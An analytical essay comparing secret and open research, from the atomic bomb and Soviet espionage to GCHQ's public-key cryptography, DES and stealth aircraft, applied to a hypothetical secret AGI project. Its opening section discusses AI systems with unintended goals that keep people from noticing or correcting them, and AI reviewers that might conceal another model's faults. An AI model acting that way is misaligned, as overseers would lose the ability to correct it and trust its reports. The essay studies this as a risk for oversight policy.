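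### A project that leads but misjudges itself

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo is worried because he expects that a company could keep such a project secret. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and predicts that a company's leaders will try to hide it while using it to automate their research and build much more powerful systems. He says secrecy could fail if training needed something hard to conceal, such as learning from millions of customers, but he does not expect this.

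Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for ensuring that the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. The president would lack the expertise to assess the technical case, and the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo compares this with a moment in the Manhattan Project when some physicists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to face equally grave arguments, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

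This view is compatible with a surge because a project can make its systems more capable without understanding them better. Developers can see whether a new system completes more tasks or trains better models, but it is much harder for them to tell whether it has the goals they intended. Kokotajlo points out that some faults would lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. A single fault of this kind could be catastrophic once developers had trusted a very capable system with access and responsibility. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that lacks the intended goals, run by people who think it has them.

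He contrasts AI with rockets. SpaceX simulates its launches using well-understood physics and decades of measurements, yet some of its rockets have exploded. Its engineers then find the fault and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws to predict what goals a model will acquire in training, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to checking AI systems. He would keep model parameters from terrorists, but he wants companies to publish what their best internal systems can do and why they consider them safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. If the "few dozen" people who would otherwise do the checking number thirty, this access alone would multiply the number of people checking by more than 300.

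The benefit of that depends on how hard the faults are to find and how differently people look for them. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of spotting a particular fault, independently of the others. Thirty reviewers would find it about 26% of the time and 300 about 95% of the time, so adding more after that would help little. If each reviewer's chance is only 0.01%, thirty will almost certainly miss the fault, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. But these figures don't hold if everyone uses the same tests and those tests don't reveal the fault. Ten outsiders with unfamiliar methods could then be more useful than a thousand who repeat the company's own checks.

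The nuclear laboratories provide some evidence that experts working in secret can become overconfident. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American designers came to rely more on their computer programs during a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958. One veteran recalled that people began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, a single result showed that the designers had badly underestimated how their weapons changed with age. In 1993, 22 current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss the laboratory's future. One warned that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, particularly their own designs.

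The same history is evidence against Kokotajlo's argument, because it shows that a small secret group can contain serious critics. The United States had only about fifty to seventy fully experienced weapons designers in the late 1980s, not many more than the few dozen judges in his argument. Rival colleagues attacked one another's proposals, and designers took their results to senior staff for review. But these critics also had nuclear tests, which rarely left any doubt about whether a weapon had worked. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest where no test gives such a clear result.

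A closed project could also admit a few outsiders without opening its work to thousands, as Anthropic did with METR. This is probably the best practical answer to Kokotajlo, since a small team with good access might learn more than a large group with little. It depends on the company letting the outsiders see what they ask for and report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could report. The company could also use AI reviewers, but if they came from the same training as the system under review, they might share its faults or help conceal them.

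Kokotajlo once thought the drawbacks of openness outweighed its benefits because announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but he now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to learn of a secret project through spying, just as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while its leaders hid it from most of Congress. He concedes that wider access would leave the final decisions with the same small group, although more of their critics would know what they were deciding.

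## How much secret weapons programs took from published science

The secret American atomic bomb project started from results that any physicist could read. In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons, uncharged particles from the atomic nucleus, could split uranium. A review article published in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers on this process, called nuclear fission, that had appeared since the discovery. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) gives a partial list of nine discoveries that together showed how to build a bomb. Scientists had published five of them by the spring of 1939.

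### Physicists try to keep fission secret

If a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons, these could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, perhaps with enormous explosive force. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared for years that such a reaction could be used in a weapon, and early in 1939 he began asking colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" But he agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia group asked a journal to delay publishing the group's papers showing that fission did release neutrons.

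Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published the same finding. Szilard wanted Columbia to withhold its results anyway, because "we could know his results and he would not know our results". He thought this would eventually force Joliot to join the pact. Any group that stops publishing has the same advantage, because it can still read the work of everyone who continues.

Joliot was not persuaded. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual agreement, and feared that others would publish first and take the credit the team needed to raise money for nuclear power. They also expected private copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments,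 and both countries began official research.

A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as Germany was defeating France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. A committee of physicists then decided what to withhold, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit. Jeremy Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that when researchers in California discovered plutonium that December, they submitted their findings to a journal, but the details stayed out of print until after the war.

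Fermi and a colleague found that a common material would work in a reactor, but their measurement was kept secret. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940, got it wrong and turned to a much rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. This is far from certain, because the German project had other weaknesses, but its scientists did lose the chance to find their mistake by reading an American journal. A secret project could benefit from reading its rivals' work without sharing its own only while those rivals kept publishing.

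### Flerov and the missing papers

Soviet physicists followed foreign research closely. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, Maslov proposed military work on atomic energy and cited recent papers, "most of them published abroad". Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives a more direct example in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). He says a published paper by the physicist Rudolf Peierls, on how much uranium an explosive chain reaction would require, became the basis of the secret memorandum that started Britain's bomb project, and that two Soviet physicists used it for their own calculations.

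Historians and analysts disagree about how strong Soviet nuclear physics was. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, a team at Rand, an American research organisation, judged from papers published in 1939 and 1940 that it was as advanced as any country's. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it was not very strong, and that Soviet physicists were frustrated by the pace of Western discoveries and the delays in hearing about them. Both could be right, because good papers show what physicists understood but not how long they had waited for news from abroad. Even when all research is published openly, a distant reader may start some months behind.

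The American censorship also drew attention to the work it was meant to hide. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who wanted his country to resume nuclear research during the war, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on the subject. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one.

It is unclear whether the letter made much difference. A Soviet agent had already obtained the British government's MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Moscow also had intelligence about German work. But Flerov had inferred the existence of a hidden project from public journals alone. Nuclear physics was a small field, and its leading authors had all stopped publishing at about the same time, so he could tell what they were working on, though not what they had found.

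### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, within days of bombing Nagasaki, the US government published an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the strict head of the Manhattan Project, approved its release. Smyth later explained that the people responsible for secrecy also wanted the report, because so many people had worked on the bomb that complete secrecy was impossible, and an official account would limit what anyone else could disclose.

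The report left out important technical details but was still very useful to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who describes the report as a general guide, a "checklist of problems that needed to be solved" and a textbook for the thousands of engineers drafted into the Soviet project. The report also showed how large an effort was required, and its omissions hinted at which approaches had failed. Gordin thinks the critics who objected to its release were more right than wrong. Groves had protected the most advanced technical secrets, but the critics saw how much time a rival could save by knowing the general outline.

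The same distinction applies to any secret project that announces its successes. Even if the project withholds every technical detail, rivals can learn from the announcement which goal is reachable and roughly what it costs.

### What espionage saved

Soviet agents made up fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees, but they supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. The Soviet government was slow to use the intelligence it received. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, when German troops were approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that it was disinformation, and nobody acted on it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the Soviet project, saw the report about a year later.

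Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the information came from. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the others investigated them independently. This added to his reputation for scientific intuition. Even the few scientists who saw Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb had to check everything in it, because they could not be sure it was reliable.

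This checking makes it hard to say how much time the spying saved. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the American test. Holloway estimates that the test would have been possible by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. By that estimate, espionage shortened the American lead by between a quarter and nearly a half.

An early official estimate was similar. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, partly by sparing it false leads. The staff had no access to Soviet records and did not know about Ted Hall, who turned out to be among the most important spies. Their four included a scientist who had fled east but had not been shown to be a spy.

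Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the Soviet Union saved any time, given how laboriously its scientists checked and adapted the stolen data, but he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right. However, it also calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess. A saving of one to three years is therefore plausible, but nobody has derived it from a detailed reconstruction of the project.

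The question has also been a matter of pride in Russia. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Yulii Khariton had led the bomb's design, so he had an interest in the answer, as did the retired intelligence officers on the other side. Holloway credits both the spies and the physicists, because it took very good physicists to use the intelligence.

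Stolen work can mislead. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, which helped to start the Soviet effort to build one. According to David Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, American theorists had established by 1950 that these ideas were wrong, but Soviet scientists kept trying to make the same approach work until early 1954. The hydrogen bomb they tested in 1953 used a separate design of their own. A spy may pass on a rival's idea without learning that the rival has abandoned it. If the American ideas had appeared in a journal, the refutation would probably have appeared there too.

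People inside the American project were poor judges of their own lead. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Michael Gordin finds that those with the most secret information generally expected the Soviet bomb to take longest. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, using public knowledge, estimated five years in 1946. Groves correctly expected shortages of uranium and industrial capacity to hold the Soviet Union back, but he failed to anticipate how ruthlessly Stalin would force the work through. He also seems to have ignored the spies. Gordin does not think that Groves overrated the difficulty of the physics.

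### A bomb design from open sources

By the 1960s much more of the relevant science was public. In the spring of 1964 the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources alone. This was the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country that might acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, identifies them as David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966.

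The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give anything away. The physicists learned whether their design would work only after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told Dobson that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. An internal State Department notice also called the design workable.

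This is probably the closest thing to a direct test of the reading asymmetry. Three people with a library and computers but almost no outside feedback reached a result that had once required some of the world's best physicists. Unlike those physicists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of later research in related fields. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

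The experiment shows that the open literature was enough for a design by 1967, but not when it first became enough, because nobody had tried the same exercise in 1950 or 1960. Building a weapon from a design also took labor that publications could not replace. The Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people by 1951, most of them in mining and construction.

### Biology and the damage done by Lysenko

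The American biological weapons programme drew heavily on civilian science when it began in the Second World War. Ira Baldwin, a bacteriologist at the University of Wisconsin, became the first scientific director of its main laboratory, at Camp Detrick in Maryland. The professional society of American microbiologists later kept a committee to advise the laboratory, but dissolved the committee in 1968 after members objected. These ties gave the programme expert advice and helped it recruit, but the advisers were too few to end its isolation from most life scientists.

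Foreign journals could not easily undo the damage that Trofim Lysenko did to the Soviet programme. Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, rejected modern genetics and used the Communist Party's power against scientists who defended it. According to the New York Review of Books, his campaign destroyed Soviet genetics and demoralised biologists. They could have learned from foreign papers that Lysenko was wrong, but they risked dismissal or arrest if they said so. His influence collapsed only in the mid-1960s. In the 1970s the government greatly expanded its secret biological work, partly because leading scientists had warned that the country was far behind in molecular biology. The new institutes relied on foreign publications to catch up.

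Soviet physics came under similar attack from Marxist philosophers but survived. After the war the authorities suppressed a renewed campaign against it because they needed physicists for the bomb. The two fields had the same government and similar access to foreign work, so the difference was whether scientists could act on what they read. A secret project with a favoured theory, or a leader nobody dares contradict, may likewise gain little from published research that could correct its mistakes.

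### What a project loses by only reading

In the simplest version of the asymmetry, a secret project starts with the same knowledge as open science and loses only outsiders' comments on its work. The nuclear record supports the claim about the starting point reasonably well, since Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union all began with largely the same published physics.

A secret project loses more than outside criticism. When scientists publish a discovery, other people build on it, and the discoverers can then use what those people find. Nearly one hundred papers in 1939 built on the German chemists' discovery of fission, and most of them would not have existed if the chemists had kept it secret.

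Researchers who work in secret also lose the credit their careers depend on. Szilard recognised this when he proposed paying young physicists extra if they agreed not to publish. A wartime government can appeal to patriotism, and a rich company can pay very high salaries, so this loss is easier to make up for than the loss of follow-up research. Large numbers of AI systems might eventually do some of that follow-up research inside a project, without needing credit. Until then, a project loses more by hiding a surprising discovery than by hiding a routine improvement, because a surprising discovery opens more questions for others to pursue.

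### AI companies as readers

Almost from the start, AI companies have benefited from reading open research while withholding some of their own. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study are a more recent example of withholding.

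Withholding a method does not always protect it for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper describing its training. OpenAI must have had its result for some time before releasing o1, so its lead was longer than four months. But once o1 was public, researchers elsewhere knew that the approach worked, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

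OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also used outputs from OpenAI's models. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

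The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. None of these statements measures how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation, so the dispute resembles the old argument between Soviet physicists and spies.

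Through distillation, a secret project can learn from a competitor's public model even when the competitor publishes no papers, and without offering a model of its own. It gets examples of the competitor's answers, including the mistakes, but not the method that produced the model. This should help a project catch up more than pull ahead, because the answers contain little guidance on how to surpass the model that wrote them. Distillation also stops working at the frontier if the leading companies keep their best models internal, because an outsider then has no answers to copy unless someone steals the model or its outputs.

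How much a rival would gain from theft depends on why the leader is ahead. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spies matter most when the lead comes from a few abstract ideas, which are easy to pass on. They matter less if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that existing techniques would produce transformative AI if developers made the models large enough. A rival would then mainly need chips and money. The essay also notes that spies cannot easily copy tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

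### When the open literature falls behind

The asymmetry depends on others continuing to publish. To see what happens as they stop, suppose ten laboratories each make one discovery a year, all different and equally valuable. Each can use its own discoveries and any that the others publish.

| Laboratories that publish | Discoveries a publishing laboratory can use each year | Discoveries a secret laboratory can use each year | Secret laboratory's advantage |
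|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

A laboratory does best when it is the only one keeping secrets. As others stop publishing, it has fewer discoveries to use each year, but its advantage over open science grows. If all ten stop, each has only its own discovery to use. Every laboratory gains by withholding its work, whatever the others do, but when all of them do so, they progress more slowly than if they had all published. Joliot's team faced the reverse problem in 1939, when the pact would have worked only if everyone had kept quiet.

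If the laboratories are unequal, with one making five of the ten yearly discoveries and five others making one each, the leader can use all ten as soon as it stops publishing, while the others can use only five. This gives it an immediate advantage of 100%, even though the others have not changed their behaviour. The unequal split is closer to the situation in AI, where a few companies have most of the computing power for large experiments. The calculation leaves out lost follow-up research, leaks and employees who change jobs, all of which would reduce the leader's advantage. It also assumes that no two laboratories make the same discovery, but in practice others would rediscover some of what the leader hid.

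For a hidden project starting in late 2026, matching the open literature would no longer be enough to match the best AI companies. It would have to rediscover what they have stopped publishing, hire people who already know it, or steal it. A leading company that closed itself off would keep its own unpublished methods and could still read everyone else's papers. It could therefore move further ahead of open science without working any faster than before, because its competitors would no longer learn from its discoveries.

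## Secret research that led the open world: codes and stealth aircraft

The nuclear projects began with published physics. In cryptography, by contrast, secret organisations have reached basic results years before anyone published them. Stealth aircraft fall in between, because their designers built a secret lead partly on a published theory.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. By the 1960s, armed forces needed so many keys that managing them was a serious burden. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone there, including him, thought secure messages obviously required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative.

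Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company about protecting phone calls. The recipient added noise to the line, which drowned out the speech for an eavesdropper, and then subtracted the same noise. The two speakers needed no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether written messages could be protected the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could. His internal report of January 1970 described three look-up tables that would make this possible but were far too large to build.

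Ellis had found the principle of public-key cryptography. It works like a padlock that the recipient hands out open. Anyone can use it to lock a message in a box, but only the recipient has the key.

GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers spent more than three years looking for a practical version. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had joined six weeks earlier, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it overnight. He had been studying number theory at Oxford and knew that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already failed.

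A toy example shows how his method works. The recipient chooses the primes 5 and 7 and announces only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate two more exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 18³ by 5 also leaves 2, so the message must be 2. An eavesdropper would need the primes to decode the message this way, and nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long.

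Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method in January 1974. That autumn he devised a simpler one, which lets two strangers agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can tap. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, by which time academics had independently discovered the same methods.

| Result | Reached at GCHQ | Published openly | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
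| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A working method based on two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| A way to agree on a secret number | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |

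GCHQ's lead over open science shrank with each result. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a working method, while academics published one ten months after Diffie and Hellman first proposed the idea in print. The academics took somewhat longer than that in practice, because Diffie and Hellman must have had the idea for some time before it appeared.

The dates depend on GCHQ's word. In Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999), the historian Judith Field complained that the agency had released the papers only as web pages and would not supply the originals, so nobody could rule out later changes. Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim, though he had more reason than most to object.

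### Why GCHQ made little use of it

Cost was the main reason GCHQ did not use the new methods. Williamson's internal memo *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Ellis had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but the special hardware needed to make the methods usable would have cost too much. Cocks still thinks GCHQ's decision was correct at the time.

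The inventors also lacked confidence. Williamson took almost two years to write up his better method, partly because, he admitted, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption." He had no proof that it was secure, which worried him even though he knew the same was true of ordinary ciphers. He also regretted that he could not follow a recent open paper on the difficulty of computations. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best specialists anywhere in the world. Williamson's method was sound, but he did not have enough qualified people trying to break it. Critics of secret research usually worry about a different problem, mistakes that nobody catches.

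Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer outside government, offers another explanation in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). He argues that GCHQ never understood the significance of what it had. Armed forces pass keys down a chain of command and rarely need to talk securely to strangers, whereas businesses do so constantly. Schneier goes too far in saying that the British did not see their invention as a solution to key management, because Ellis started from that problem. His argument is stronger for digital signatures, which let a recipient verify who sent a message. According to Cocks's *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (2008), GCHQ was concerned about authentication, but the solution came from Diffie and Hellman.

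Secrecy also kept the idea from people on GCHQ's own side who could have used it. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work at once. By 1986 RSA was running in monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site. Cocks himself learned that others had rediscovered his method when he happened to read about it in the same magazine.

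The open world was also slow to profit. Commercial products appeared only around 1985, and the SSL standard for secure web connections followed in 1994, once ordinary computers were fast enough and the internet had created demand. Academics spent the intervening years improving the theory and attacking one another's proposals, so the open methods had been tested for years before the market arrived. By 1982, for example, Shamir had broken a rival scheme that Ralph Merkle and Hellman published in 1978.

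### Sixteen years with a secret attack

A longer lead came from work on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed and the US government adopted in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but would not explain some of its design choices, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained those choices in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and had built DES to resist it.

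DES repeatedly mixes the message with a secret key and passes the result through fixed tables. Anyone trying to trace a single message soon gets lost, because the unknown key affects every step. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker instead arranges for a machine holding the key to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The key alters both messages in a pair identically, so it cancels out when the attacker compares what goes into a table:

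(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where *k* is part of the key and ⊕ marks the positions at which two strings of bits differ. The tables then turn some differences into others more often than chance would. For one input difference in DES's first table, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. With enough pairs, such biases reveal the key.

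IBM chose its tables to keep these biases small. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, it kept the reasons secret, because the attack worked on many other ciphers and publishing it would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. The lead was therefore at least 16 years, or 14 if one counts a 1988 paper by Bert den Boer that contained some of the ideas.

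Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the main claim against the cipher itself. Biham and Shamir's attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES, so it is useless in practice. DES would be very unlikely to resist the attack so well if its designers had never heard of it. Hellman and several colleagues had worked out some of the design rules from the published tables in 1976, but outsiders didn't understand what the rules were for until 14 years later.

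IBM's long lead in one technique did not give it a general lead in the field. The same team missed linear cryptanalysis, which an outsider, Mitsuru Matsui, developed in the early 1990s. This attack needs about a tenth as much text as IBM's technique and does not require the attacker to choose the text. Coppersmith recalled no design rule aimed specifically at it. A related rule gave some protection, and he said a stronger version would have helped.

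DES also had a kind of outside validation, since NSA staff did not answer to IBM, but the agency had its own aims. According to an internal NSA history, the agency helped IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all possible keys, while pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all took 1/256 of the work that a 64-bit key would have required. A secret project that can consult only a few cleared reviewers has to rely on them even if their aims differ from its own.

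### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

An aircraft's shape affects how much of a radar signal it sends back. Older methods of calculating this dealt poorly with edges and tips. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev showed, in a book published openly in 1962, how to add the effect of the electric currents that a radar wave sets up near those edges and tips. According to EurAsian Times, Soviet officials let him publish because they saw no significant military or economic value in the work.

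The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, realised that the theory could help predict how visible a design would be to radar. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* says the theory became central to the design methods of Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive development division. The division's test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, and the F-117 developed from it entered service in October 1983.

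Measuring Lockheed's lead over open science makes little sense, because no university was trying to build a stealth fighter. The open world was 15 years ahead on the theory, and Lockheed's engineering lead was over other governments.

Ufimtsev's book was only part of the reason Lockheed succeeded. Soviet officials had the book nine years before Lockheed's engineers did and made little use of it. Sandboxx's *The birth of stealth* notes that American companies had been designing aircraft to evade radar since at least 1957, when Convair began preliminary work on its Kingfish. Lockheed's engineers were already looking for a method like Ufimtsev's when they came across his, and their government was willing to pay for the result.

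### What the successes have in common

Very few people were needed for the decisive step in each case. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson each had their main idea more or less alone, Coppersmith names ten developers of DES, and Overholser recognised that Ufimtsev's theory was useful before his employer did. Groups this small could keep a secret without dividing the work so strictly that colleagues stopped talking to each other.

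They also had colleagues to talk to. Ellis wrote that professional cryptographers work in closed communities large enough "to ensure quality while maintaining secrecy". Cocks says people at GCHQ shared half-formed ideas more freely than academics did, because nobody there was competing for public credit. Polanyi's argument leaves out this advantage of secrecy. But Cocks had no time to keep up with the relevant academic theory, and he thought secret research needed fresh ideas from outside. As chief mathematician he pushed for closer links with universities, and he later set up an institute in Bristol whose academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems.

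All the projects could easily check whether something worked. Cocks could encrypt a number and see whether it decrypted correctly, IBM could try an attack on a weakened cipher, and Lockheed could point a radar at a model. Security is much harder to check, because it means that nobody will ever find a way in. This worried Williamson, and IBM fell short here on linear cryptanalysis. Open review doesn't guarantee security either. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found a serious attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert scrutiny.

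The projects differed most in their customers. A bank was waiting for IBM's cipher, and the Air Force could fly Lockheed's aircraft against real radars. GCHQ's discovery was the most important of the three, but its owner used it least. The inventors' only customer was their own agency, which turned it down because of the price.

### The secrets that historians get to see

Historians know about these cases because somebody chose to reveal them. GCHQ released its papers when Cocks was about to give a public lecture on related work and expected awkward questions. Coppersmith wanted to clear DES of suspicion. An agency has less reason to publicise a secret project that achieved nothing in ten years.

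Selective disclosure could badly distort the record. If 10 of 100 secret projects gained a lead of several years, and governments eventually disclosed 60% of those successes but only 5% of the 90 failures, historians would know of six successes and four or five failures. They might then conclude that secret projects usually succeed, even though only one in ten did.

Some failures of secret research do become public. In the 1950s the CIA tried to make its U-2 spy plane harder to detect, but Soviet radar still tracked it. Lockheed's Senior Prom, a stealthy cruise missile based on Have Blue, did well in tests but never went into production. The NSA history describes a large project of the late 1970s whose managers decided to "plan for success" and start building equipment before the breakthrough it depended on. Its director estimated that only 5% of the money was wasted, because the equipment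 proved useful for other work. A senior official said that "the operation was successful, but the patient died." The project's goal is still withheld from the published text.

Censors also hide successes. When the NSA released parts of its history, *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "In a New History of NSA, Its Spies' Successes Are [Redacted]" (listed in the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities*, 2008). An agency that can read a rival's messages loses that ability if it says so, so codebreaking may have produced longer leads than outsiders know about. Claims of such leads still need records to support them. In the early 1980s Diffie heard that the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had claimed the agency discovered public-key methods before its rivals in the universities, but by 1999 nobody had substantiated this.

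These biases make it impossible to say how often secret research leads open research, but a single well-documented case is enough to show that it sometimes does.

### How far the cases apply to AI

GCHQ's lead lasted for years partly because few people outside were looking. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone beyond governments worked on cryptography professionally. With more groups searching, a secret idea is rediscovered sooner. If one group would take 30 years on average to find an idea, and is equally likely to find it at any moment, then the first of five such groups working independently would find it after six years on average, and the first of a hundred after less than four months. AI has far more researchers than cryptography had in 1973, so a secret idea that others can test on ordinary computers should not stay exclusive for long. An idea that shows its worth only in a very large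 training run should stay exclusive longer, because few organisations can afford to look for it.

An AI company is also much less likely than GCHQ to leave a good idea unused. It can test a new training method within weeks by measuring whether the resulting model improves, and its customers or its own automated researchers can then use the model. So although the GCHQ case is good evidence that a small closed group can have an important idea first, it gives little reason to expect that an AI company would waste one.

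DES has a closer parallel in AI safety. A company can train a model to resist every form of misuse or misbehaviour the company knows about, possibly including some that nobody has published. Its tests will not cover forms it has never thought of, just as IBM's design rules did not fully protect DES against Matsui's attack. Outsiders could at least study every table in DES, but they cannot examine a model that a company keeps internal.

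The stealth programme is the best match for today's closed AI companies. Lockheed took a published theory, added money, skilled engineers and a demanding customer, and could measure each improvement for itself. OpenAI did much the same with Google's transformer. Such a lead can last even when everyone knows the underlying idea, if rivals cannot easily pay for the engineering.

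## Equipment and chips: how far secret projects depend on suppliers

A secret project can read journals without alerting anyone, but when it orders a machine, the supplier learns that somebody wants one. Secret weapons programmes have had to order ore, machine tools and sometimes whole factories, and these orders have exposed several of the programmes. AI projects need chips, which only a few firms can make.

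### The industry behind the first bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and around nine-tenths of that went to building factories and producing nuclear material. The army could not run such plants itself, so it hired companies. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus one dollar. Subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide operated uranium plants in Tennessee. Much of the ore came from a Belgian mining company, whose director had shipped over a thousand tons from the Congo to New York before the project existed. When copper ran short, the US Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to replace it.

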